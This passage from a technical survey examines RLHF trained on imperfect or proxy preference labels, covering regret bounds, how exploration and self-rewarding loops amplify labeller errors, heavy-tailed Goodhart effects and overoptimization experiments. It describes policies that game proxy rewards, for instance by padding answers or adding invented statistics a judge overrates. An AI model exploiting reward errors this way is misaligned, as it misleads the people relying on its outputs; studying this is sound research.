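Some theorems cover the case where the labels come from one function and the regret is computed from another. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a learner over K episodes. In each episode, the learner and a reference policy each produce a response (or, more generally, a sequence of actions), and M sources each label the pair. The sources can be people, reward models or simple rules. An ideal oracle would prefer the learner's response with probability p*, and a source prefers it with probability p, which may differ. Shi and colleagues assume that, for each source, the differences |p − p*| add up to at most ω over the K episodes.

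The regret in this work is human regret, because it uses the ideal oracle. The value of a policy is the probability that the ideal oracle prefers its response to the reference policy's, and there is no KL term. If the learner knows how its actions change the situation, as it does when each action just adds a word to a text, the regret is of the order of

√(K/M) + ω,

leaving out logarithms and the dimension of the reward features. The first term is the cost of noise in the labels, and more sources reduce it. The second is the cost of the sources' errors, and there M does not appear.

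A lower bound of the same form, the larger of √(K/M) and ω, shows that no algorithm can remove the second term. For the ω part, suppose one action beats the reference with probability 0.55, another does so with probability 0.5, and every source answers by tossing a fair coin. The sources then deviate from the ideal oracle by 0.05, and only when the learner picks the better action, so over 10,000 episodes the deviations add up to at most 500. The labels contain no information about which action is better, so under at least one of the two possible assignments of these probabilities, the learner picks the worse action at least half the time on average, and its average regret is at least 250.

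Learners that ignore possible errors can do much worse. Shi and colleagues consider one that pools all the labels and explores optimistically, allowing only for random noise. In the worst case, its regret is on the order of ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With one source, 10,000 episodes and ω = 10, that is about 1,000, against about 110 for their own algorithm, constants aside. They rely on earlier work on corrupted bandits for the central step of this proof and don't construct the bad case themselves. Their algorithm avoids the factor of ω by giving less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, since a wrong label does most damage where few other labels can outweigh it.

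These results are useful when ω is small compared with K, but with a fixed proxy oracle it usually isn't. In the three-response example, when both responses come from the reference policy, the oracle's preference probability differs from people's by 0.018 on average. But the oracle prefers C to the other two responses, and without a KL penalty its labels lead the learner to write C every time. The average difference is then 0.44, so over 10,000 such episodes ω is about 4,400. People would prefer C to the reference policy's response 33 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for A, so the actual regret is about 2,400. Doubling the number of episodes doubles both ω and the regret. Shi and colleagues conclude that if ω is proportional to K, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than K.

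Adding sources doesn't help if they share the bias. Suppose a hundred judges all have this oracle's reward function. Between C and A, people would choose C 27 per cent of the time. Each judge chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and averaging their labels doesn't change that rate. The hundred labels reduce the random noise to a tenth, which makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. The bound reflects this, because the errors dominate once ω exceeds √(K/M). Over 10,000 episodes, that happens when the average deviation per label passes 0.01 with one source, or 0.001 with a hundred.

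The algorithm also requires an upper limit on ω, set in advance. If the developer sets it too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and only the trivial bound K remains. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a practical default, which protects against nearly perfect oracles.

Two older lines of work address related problems. Research on corruption-robust bandits, from which Shi and colleagues take their weighting, assumes that an adversary tampers with a limited amount of the feedback, which in a dueling bandit would mean flipping some of the labels. Methods that treat wrong preference labels as rare outliers also need the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the total number of labels, as Shi and colleagues note in their survey of the field. A proxy oracle's errors are not deliberate, but they continue for as long as it gives labels.

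*Misspecified* linear bandits are closer to the case of a fixed oracle. The feedback is accurate, but the learner can fit only linear rewards, and the true reward differs from the nearest linear one by up to some ζ. The regret bounds have a term proportional to ζT. Shi and colleagues' bound has the same form if every label's probability is off by up to ζ, since ω can then be as large as ζK. A richer class of rewards can help the linear learner because its labels are accurate, but a learner that already has a flexible reward model and gets its labels from r̂ would only fit r̂ more closely.

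A better algorithm can't solve this problem using proxy labels alone. If one population's reward is r* and another's is r̂, the proxy oracle gives the same labels for both, so the algorithm produces the same policies. In the three-response example with the KL penalty and β = 0.25, every policy falls short of the optimum by at least 0.127 for at least one of the two populations. The algorithm needs some labels from people to determine which population it is serving.

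### Reading a bound alongside a simulated experiment

There are two consistent ways to read a paper that proves a theorem about r* and then simulates the raters, as Xiong and colleagues do with UltraRM-13B.

If r* is UltraRM-13B's reward in both parts, the experiment is roughly a fair test of the theorem, since the labeller and the evaluator are the same function, as the theorem requires. The theorem describes a run with human labels if r* is instead what people want, and the experiment isn't such a run. It is a mistake to combine the two readings and conclude from the theorem that the policy in the experiment came close to what people want.

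Under the first reading, we can still draw a conclusion about how many labels the algorithm would need from people, as long as they choose roughly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and their reward function is about as hard to learn as UltraRM-13B's.

A developer who plans to keep using the model as the labeller also needs to know the size of the oracle error. If someone could show that ε is at most 0.01, with β = 0.1, the floor would be at most 0.0005. In a round with a proxy shortfall of 0.05, the human shortfall would then lie between about 0.04 and 0.06, and an algorithm that did clearly better by the proxy's standard would also do better by people's. With an oracle like the one in the three-response example, the algorithm that does better by the proxy's standard can do worse by people's. At β = 0.25, the algorithm that learns faster from the labels is the first to reach a policy that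 writes C two thirds of the time.

No benchmark score supplies such an ε, because the limit has to hold for responses that the policy hasn't written yet.

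## How exploration interacts with errors in the labels

Exploration algorithms deliberately steer the policy towards responses it has rarely written, and those are the responses for which a developer has the least evidence about the labeller. How much harm this does depends on where the learner's mistakes come from. Write r_t for the learner's reward model in round t. Its error has two parts:

r_t − r* = (r_t − r̂) + δ.

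The part in brackets is the *estimation error*, which shrinks as labels accumulate. The oracle error δ does not.

### What an uncertainty bonus measures

An optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose reward is uncertain, so that the policy tries them. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) measures this uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, a reward model that takes an extra random input and returns a different reward for each value of it. A wide spread of rewards means high uncertainty. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses an ensemble of 100 small networks for the same purpose. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) interprets another kind of bonus as a confidence region, the set of reward functions that explain the labels nearly as well as the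 best one does. The algorithm acts on the most favourable function in that set.

All these methods compute uncertainty from the labels collected so far. If the labels come from r̂, that uncertainty measures how much the learner still has to find out about r̂, not about people's preferences.

Suppose the worse explanation of the blue sky is padded, and the proxy oracle rewards padding enough to rate this explanation 0.5 above the better one, while people rate it 0.5 below. With n sampled labels on this pair, the learner's estimate of the gap has a standard error of 1/√(np(1 − p)), with p = 0.62. After ten labels, a typical 95 per cent interval for the padded explanation's advantage runs from −0.8 to 1.8, which includes people's value of −0.5. After 100 labels it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which excludes that value, and after 10,000 it runs from 0.46 to 0.54. The interval is then about a thirtieth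 as wide as after ten labels, so the exploration bonus is almost gone, but the learner's estimate is still off by a full point.

A developer who monitors the spread will see it fall and could easily conclude that the reward model is becoming reliable. Detecting oracle error would require a different measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement among several proxy oracles or between the oracle and people.

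### More weight on the same errors

With a fixed proxy oracle, exploration and labelling can reinforce a mistake as follows.

1. The bonus leads the policy to write a kind of response that the reference policy seldom writes, say an explanation with an impressive but invented statistic.
2. The proxy oracle overrates such responses and prefers this one to a plain explanation.
3. The learner's reward model fits the label, so its estimate for such responses rises and its uncertainty about them falls.
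4. The policy update gives them more probability. The bonus is no longer needed, because the estimated reward is now high enough without it.
5. The next round samples more of them, and the oracle labels them by the same r̂, which confirms the estimate.

The oracle's error δ on each response is the same in every round, but the average δ over the responses that the policy writes rises.

In a small set of sample answers in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO on labels from a reward model made Gemma 2 and Llama 3 write at greater length, with more bold type and paragraph breaks. The reward model did not change, so the policies must have moved towards its preferences. The effect doesn't require training. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), language models revised their own answers for up to ten rounds using their own feedback, and the improvement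 they estimated was much larger than the real one.

Selection is enough to cause this. Suppose a prompt has sixteen candidate responses, and r* and δ for each are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, so the oracle has no overall bias. The highest of sixteen standard normal draws averages 1.77, and r̂ has a standard deviation of √2, so the response with the highest r̂ has an average proxy score of about 2.50. Since r* and δ contribute to r̂ in the same way, half of this average, 1.25, is true quality and half is error.

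The winner is still well above the candidates' average quality of zero. But a perfect oracle would have picked a response with a true quality of 1.77, and the noisy oracle needs about 100 candidates to match that. If the errors had twice the standard deviation, only a fifth of the winner's score would be true quality.

A KL-penalized policy also selects for error, and calculus shows when this makes people worse off. Take the optimal policy for r̂ and strengthen the optimization by raising 1/β. For a given prompt, the average true reward changes at the rate

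Cov(r*, r̂) = Var(r*) + Cov(r*, δ),

where the variance and covariances are over the policy's current responses. The true reward therefore keeps rising unless the oracle overrates bad responses so much that Cov(r*, δ) falls below −Var(r*). If r* and δ are independent over the reference policy's responses, they remain independent under the trained policy, and its average true reward is the same as it would be with a perfect oracle and the same β. The policy just ends up further from π_ref than it needed to, because it has optimized the errors as well.

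Unfamiliar responses can break this independence even if the oracle doesn't overrate them on average. Suppose 95 per cent of the reference policy's responses are of a familiar kind with a true reward of 0.5, which the oracle scores correctly. The other 5 per cent are unfamiliar and have a true reward of 0, and the oracle's errors on them are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of an unfamiliar response by

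exp(−m/β + s²/(2β²)),

where m is how much worse the unfamiliar kind is and s is the standard deviation of the errors. Both are 0.5 here. The optimal policy for r̂ writes unfamiliar responses 3 per cent of the time at β = 0.5, 5 per cent at β = 0.25, 33 per cent at β = 0.15 and 99 per cent at β = 0.1. (The last figure requires some responses with errors five standard deviations above the mean, but there are a great many possible texts.) An audit of a random sample would find no bias for or against the unfamiliar kind. The policy doesn't write a random sample, though. It favours the ones with the largest errors.

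### When the policy is its own judge

The errors themselves can grow if the judge changes along with the policy. Write δ_t for the judge's error in round t. From one round to the next, the policy's average error changes by

(E_{π_{t+1}}[δ_t] − E_{π_t}[δ_t]) + E_{π_{t+1}}[δ_{t+1} − δ_t].

The difference in brackets comes from the policy moving towards responses that the judge already overrated. The final term comes from the change in the judge, so it is zero for a fixed proxy oracle.

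*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simple case in which the current policy is also the reference policy, and the reward of a response is the logarithm of its probability under that policy. With β = 1, the Gibbs formula makes each new policy proportional to the square of the last one. If the policy starts by writing the padded explanation 60 per cent of the time and the better one 40 per cent, the padded one's share rises to 69, 84 and 96 per cent over three rounds. Its advantage in self-reward doubles each round, from 0.4 to 3.2, so the judge's error grows too. The method amplifies whatever the policy already prefers, so the better explanation's share would have risen by the same amounts if it had started at 60 per cent. The method is therefore helpful if the policy is usually right.

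*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2 70B as both policy and judge. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored them out of five, and DPO then trained it on the best and worst. Over three successive versions, the model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 to 80.4 and then 81.7 per cent, though it got no further examples of judging. The average length of its responses also rose, from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552. When Yuan and colleagues judged responses to 50 prompts blind, the later versions did better. But they acknowledge that length may have played a part, and leave open whether the method can lead to reward hacking.

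The judge's agreement with the human rankings is rising, but those rankings cover a fixed set of responses. The judge could still be getting worse on the long responses that the policy has started to write.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, instead measure agreement on the policy's own answers, which they call *self-reward fidelity*. They train Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions and treat GPT-5's verdicts as correct. In an ordinary run, fidelity rises from 84.8 to 91.1 per cent over three rounds, and the share of good answers rises from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent. They then flip some of the labels to lower the initial fidelity, and compare a judge that changes with the policy with one that stays frozen. Both runs have the same first update, so later differences between them show the effect of changing the judge.

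| Initial fidelity | Further loss of answer quality by round 3, judge changes with policy | Further loss by round 3, judge frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

At 72.1 per cent, nearly all the later damage came from changes in the judge. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that the policy and judge share parameters, so if the labels are bad enough, an update that teaches the model to answer badly can also teach it to judge badly. They prove this for a single update and leave the behaviour over many rounds to future work. The experiment corrupted labels at random, and random errors partly cancel out, so a frozen judge with a systematic bias could do more harm than the last column suggests.

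A model that judges its own answers can get worse even without tampering. Llama-3.2-3B started with a fidelity of 71.8 per cent, but its share of good answers fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent in three rounds. *CREAM* (2024) had already noted that the gains from self-rewarding can fade after several rounds in models of about 7 billion parameters, and suggested that accumulated bias in the rewards was the cause.

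Freezing the judge also has a drawback. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, a method motivated by the concern that a judge that never improves limits the quality of the feedback and encourages reward hacking. The model therefore also evaluates its own judgments and trains on the results. Yuan and colleagues' figures suggest that a judge can improve during training, so δ can shrink as well as grow. But a model that evaluates its own judgments gets no new information about what people want, and a preference for padding could persist in its responses, its judgments and its evaluations of those judgments.

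### Errors with heavy tails

In the example with sixteen candidates, half of the winner's score was true quality because r* and δ both had normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high proxy score is usually due to one enormous error.

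Suppose a response has a proxy score of 10, which is the sum of its true reward r* and an error δ. If r* and δ are independent and standard normal, a true reward of 5 with an error of 5 is e^25 times as likely as a true reward of 0 with an error of 10. If r* is still normal but the probability that δ exceeds x is 1/x³, a true reward of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a true reward of 5 with an error of 5.

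*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty may not help. Suppose the proxy reward of responses from the reference policy π_ref is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from π_ref below ε. If the true reward is light-tailed, the most that a policy this close to π_ref can gain in true reward goes to zero as ε does.

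The proof shifts a small amount of probability to responses with extremely high proxy rewards. With the 1/x³ tail, the reference policy writes a response scoring above 1,000 once in a billion times. A policy that writes such responses 1 per cent of the time has an average proxy reward about 15 points higher, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that writes responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 times has the same gain at a divergence of only about 0.0003. If the reward were standard normal, a divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by at most 0.55.

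Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors. If r* and δ are independent and light-tailed, r* has no upper limit, and r̂ has a continuous distribution, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. They acknowledge that the independence condition is doubtful. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but only mediocre responses have any error. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then leads to mediocre responses, because only they can reach such scores through error.

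In their tests of two open reward models, the rewards were mostly light-tailed. The rewards that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that writing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests measure the tails of the reward, not of the error, and a stronger search might find something worse.

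The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a high proxy reward exist, not that training will find them. Such policies cannot exist if the reward is bounded, as the regret theorems usually assume. Comparisons also offer some protection, because labels on very uneven pairs give little information about how extreme a score is. The danger is greatest when the policy trains directly on the scores.

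### Does better exploration speed up overoptimization?

Exploration may lead to more errors in the labels because it favors unfamiliar responses. Xie and colleagues justify optimism by arguing that trying such a response is useful either way. If it is as good as the algorithm estimated, the reward is high, and if not, the learner gets information that corrects the estimate. But a proxy oracle may prefer a bad response, in which case people get a poor response and the learner gets a misleading label. This is most likely with unfamiliar responses, because a trained reward model was trained on few comparisons like them and, as in Razin and colleagues' tests, may judge them less accurately.

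Poor exploration can protect people from a proxy oracle's errors. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which explores only through the policy's own randomness, can miss the better of two responses for a long time if the reference policy rarely writes it. With constant probability, every policy in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short by at least 1/8. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. With a human oracle, this is a failure. But if only the proxy oracle rates the missed response highly, people are better off for as long as the algorithm misses it.

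If the oracle that labels responses is flawed, more efficient exploration would lead the learner sooner to the responses it overrates. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare two algorithms that use uncertainty. *Infomax* queries the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, even if previous labels have shown that a response in it is poor. *Double Thompson sampling* draws two plausible reward functions at random and compares the responses that each scores highest, so its queries concentrate on responses that might be the best. It learned faster than infomax. With a flawed oracle, the responses that might be best are the ones the oracle might score highest, so the faster algorithm would also reach the overrated ones sooner.

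This argument assumes that an exploration bonus makes the policy explore, and some bonuses don't. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine one that favours reward functions with a high best achievable value. For a reward r and a single prompt, this value is

β log E_{π_ref}[exp(r/β)].

Adding a constant to the reward of every response raises the bonus without changing the policy. Li and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, the bonus therefore has no effect on which policies the algorithm can learn. Under the forward KL penalty, which reverses the roles of the two policies, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses. This average is greatest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus pulls the policy back toward π_ref, where it started. An algorithm with such a bonus might overoptimize more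 slowly than one without it. Practical algorithms based on this idea avoid the problem through approximations. For instance, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy, which makes other responses more likely.

A bonus can also lead the policy to new responses and still produce uninformative labels. Li and Yan give an example with one response worth 1 and two worth 0. The algorithm they criticize, VPO, measures uncertainty relative to a fixed mixture made up mostly of the good response, but draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy. Until it samples the good response, it favours the two bad ones because their values relative to the good one are uncertain. It then compares the bad ones with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. If rewards can range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, there is at least a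 16 per cent chance that the shortfall stays at one half or more for about 11,000 rounds.

Xie and colleagues always compare the new response with one from the reference policy, which avoids this problem but can cause another. If the reference policy's responses are nearly always terrible, the new response nearly always wins, and the labels barely distinguish a good new response from a better one. Li and Yan instead compare responses from the two most recent policies. If the labels come from r̂, these results would describe how slowly an algorithm can learn the proxy oracle's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

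Exploration can also prevent overoptimization when estimation error is the cause. Suppose the learner's reward model overrates an unfamiliar style by 0.8, and the proxy oracle overrates it by only 0.1. Once the policy tries the style and the oracle labels the responses, the learner's error falls to about 0.1. If the learner's initial estimate is instead correct and the oracle overrates the style by 0.8, the labels raise the learner's error from zero to about 0.8. Exploration replaces the learner's error with the oracle's, so it helps if the oracle is more accurate than the learner on the responses that exploration reaches.

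Better exploration doesn't change the regret floor, so with β and the oracle fixed, it affects when overoptimization begins but not how severe it eventually becomes. In a run of limited length, exploration may determine whether overoptimization occurs at all. The eventual severity depends on β, on whether the oracle specifically overrates bad responses, and on the tails of the oracle's error distribution. If the judge changes with the policy, the outcome is no longer fixed in advance, because the labels that exploration produces also affect the judge.

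Neither experiment varies both the exploration algorithm and the errors in the labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues vary the exploration algorithm, but the same simulator gives the labels and scores the results, so the oracle error is zero by definition. Their policy also only picks the best of 100 responses from an unchanged language model, which limits how far it could move toward responses with wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues vary the errors in the labels, but not the exploration algorithm.

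Li and colleagues vary the bonus while one reward model supplies all the labels. With a Llama 3 policy and the usual KL penalty, the win rate by reward score was 73.1 per cent without a bonus and 74.3, 74.8 and 75.0 per cent with three versions of their corrected bonus. On AlpacaEval-2, where GPT-4 is the judge, the win rate was 25.7 per cent without a bonus and 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9 per cent with the three versions, in the same order. The version with the highest win rate by reward score therefore had the lowest win rate with GPT-4. Overoptimization would produce this pattern, but the differences are small, the two tests use different prompts, and the average reward scores rank the three versions in the same order as GPT-4 does.

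None of these experiments varies exploration and oracle error separately. An experimenter could do so by training four policies, with and without deliberate exploration, on labels from either a gold reward model or a flawed copy of it. The gold model would be treated as the truth and used to score all four policies. If better exploration speeds up overoptimization, the exploring policy should do better than the non-exploring one when the labels are accurate, and its advantage should shrink or reverse when the labels come from the flawed copy.

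## Experiments on overoptimization with repeated labelling

In most experiments on overoptimization, one gold reward model both labels the comparisons and scores the policy. These experiments have no oracle error by definition, so any fall in the score must come from how the learner used the labels. A few recent experiments train on one judge's labels and score with another judge, which can also reveal errors in the labeller.

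### The gold-model design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for these experiments by using a "gold" reward model in place of the human oracle, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. The gold model is a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with RLHF. It labels 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scores higher. Gao and colleagues train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They call the smaller models proxies, and each serves as the learner's reward model. They then optimize a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the proxies and record the scores that both the proxy and the gold model give its responses.

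They optimize with best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL). In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the small reward model picks one. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. In RL, PPO changes the policy itself.

The plots show both scores against d = √KL. The square root is a natural scale because, if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy at divergence K can raise the average by more than σ√(2K), which is a straight line in d. The small model's own score does rise roughly in a straight line. The gold score bends away from it and eventually falls, along the curves

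R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for RL.

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models (this β is not the KL penalty). α describes the early gains and β how quickly they fade. With best-of-n, the gain per unit of distance drops by β for every unit travelled. With RL, it drops by about 0.69β each time the distance doubles. A little calculus puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), with the whole gain lost at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. (The RL formula can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.)

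Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They attribute part of the early shortfall to selection on random error, which slows the rise in true reward without reversing it. They think the eventual fall, and so most of β, comes from the reward model's mistakes on responses unlike its training data. Larger reward models have a smaller β, while α in the RL runs hardly depends on their size. More labels also help, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

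Two other results from Gao and colleagues are less intuitive. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the more capable policy did not overoptimize sooner. Adding a KL penalty to the RL runs affected how far the policy diverged but made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

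All these labels describe responses from before the optimization. Gao and colleagues also work out what should happen if the developer stops k times along the way to collect new labels and train a new reward model. They assume that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Each round then covers d/k, and the sum of the gains is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh labels therefore add βd log k to the gold reward, but they don't reduce the losses already contained in α. The formula is also implausibly optimistic for large k, since it multiplies both the distance to the peak and the height of the peak by k. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds but left testing this to others.

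### How far one batch of labels can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeat the design with current models and ask how the gain depends on the number of labels. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the learners' reward models have between 0.6 and 4 billion. A fixed policy writes 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives up to 300,000 labelled pairs. They find that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

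√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. This fits their measurements with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent, both for best-of-n and for a reweighting of the policy's responses.

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of N normal draws lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. In the simplest case, where every labelled response could answer the prompt at hand, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by 11 per cent. The law also suggests that K should grow about as fast as log M, since a smaller K leaves information in the labels unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

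This ceiling comes from a model in which each response's reward is independent of the others, so finding a good response gives no clue about where to find a better one. Online RLHF depends on such clues, because each round samples from a policy that has moved towards the responses the labels have favoured so far. The law is therefore a useful baseline for labels collected in one batch, but it doesn't show how much repeated labelling would add.

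### People, a varied pool and a single judge

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether simulated raters reproduce the overoptimization that occurs with real ones. They took pairs of responses that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave to 10,000 instructions, and collected labels from three kinds of annotator: crowdworkers; a pool of thirteen simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random; and GPT-4 with a single prompt. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it increasingly hard, using more PPO steps or more samples per prompt. The same kind of annotator that had supplied the labels then judged the results, but without the random flips for the simulated pool.

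The win rate rose and then fell with crowdworkers and with the noisy simulated pool, but it didn't fall with GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent), but it was far more consistent with itself. A further label from GPT-4 contradicted the majority of three of its earlier ones 10 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people and 43 per cent for the simulated pool.

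Dubois and colleagues suggest that variable labels make the reward model worse and so easier to overoptimize. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the average margin by which the better response wins, so on a close pair the learner needs about four times as many labels to tell which response is better. Random flips alone seemed enough to produce overoptimization, though it was strongest when the annotators also varied. The effect therefore comes mostly from estimation error, and more labels from the same annotators should reduce it.

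Because GPT-4 also did the scoring, the GPT-4 result shows that the reward model had learned GPT-4's preferences well enough to withstand the optimization, not that people would have liked the later policies. Dubois and colleagues did have people compare one checkpoint from that run with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The checkpoint won 50 per cent of comparisons, while the starting policy won 44 per cent and a policy trained on human labels won 55 per cent. Because this covers only one checkpoint, it can't show whether people's approval later fell.

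A simulated online experiment with a very consistent labeller may therefore miss overoptimization that would appear with the same number of human labels, and may also rank algorithms wrongly. In the GPT-4 simulation, picking the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than PPO, but PPO did better with people, at 55 per cent to 51. Sampling the labels, as in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, restores only some of the missing noise.

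Consistency is an advantage in a labeller. In the human evaluation, the policy trained on the noisy pool's labels won 43 per cent of comparisons, while the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50 per cent. The pool simulated human raters better than GPT-4 did because its labels were as hard to learn from as theirs, but that difficulty also made the resulting policy worse.

### New gold labels in every round

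*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies repeated labelling, whereas Dubois and colleagues labelled their data once. The policy is Pythia-410M, a small open model with 410 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, the gold model, stands in for the human raters, and the reward models trained on its labels have 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four iterations, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model on the labels and used PPO to train the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

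After one iteration, the policy is overoptimized, and its gold score collapses to below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth iteration, policies trained from the original starting point keep a positive gold score even at high divergence, and the gap between the two reward models is much smaller. Wolf and colleagues vary the labels that each new reward model learns from, the way they combine old and new reward models, and the policy from which each iteration starts. That policy is usually the SFT model, produced by supervised fine-tuning before any RLHF.

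| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest 1,000 pairs; a sample of the same size from all iterations; all pairs pooled | Pooling is best, especially at KL divergences from 50 to 200 |
| Reward model | Latest one; mean or minimum of all their scores; average of their weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and the minimum come close to pooling the data |
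| Starting policy | SFT model; a blend of the previous start and the latest policy; latest policy | The SFT model is the most robust; the latest policy does worst |

Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as many labels as the first, so its advantage could come just from having more data. But in the runs that use only the latest 1,000 pairs, the fourth reward model learns from no more labels than the first, and the policy still no longer collapses at high divergence. The new labels must therefore help partly because they cover the kind of response that the policy has begun to write. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of repeated labelling, because 1,000 comparisons is a very small first batch. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on so few labels did little better than chance.

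The gains became small after about three iterations for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every configuration. Average scores don't show all of this overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues also compared the two reward models' full score distributions, and found that the distributions moved apart again at high divergence in every iteration, most sharply in the first.

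Policies carried over from one iteration to the next often failed to recover from overoptimization. When each iteration started from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second iteration, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its responses varied too little for training to change them much. Blending the latest policy with the version it had started from worked better and gave steady improvement, especially with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimized badly still did not recover. Starting again from the SFT model avoids the problem but discards the progress each policy had made.

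This doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated labelling, which assumes that a developer divides a given distance into k stages. In practice, that means stopping each stage before the policy has gone too far. Wolf and colleagues ran PPO for the full 6,000 steps in every iteration, so the next one could start from an already damaged policy. An online algorithm that updates after every small batch changes its policy much less between labels, but it never restarts. If the policy collapses, as happened with earlier online methods in the *Efficient Exploration at Scale* experiments, new labels alone may not restore it.

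Wolf and colleagues use the gold model both to label new data in every iteration and to measure success, so their experiments show what relabelling can fix when the labeller makes no errors. If the labeller overrated padded answers, the gap between the two reward models would still narrow, and the results would look just as good.

### Judges that train and judges that score

Two studies from 2026 use different judges for training and evaluation. Both train the policy on an AI judge's scores with GRPO, an RL algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judge scores the policy's new responses at every step, and no reward model is trained to predict its scores, so there is no estimation error of the usual kind. If the training judge's scores rise while another evaluator's fall, the two must disagree about the responses.

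In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They use it to score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, then train smaller Qwen3 judges to predict these scores. Some of the smaller judges predict the score directly. Others write out their reasoning first, and most of these are also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. They then train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scores the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

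| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores of the policies during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Rise, then fall sharply |
| 14B, direct score, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rise, then fall sharply |
| 8B, reasons first, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar overoptimization |
| 4B, reasons first, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
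| 8B, reasons first, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

(Agreement runs from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect.)

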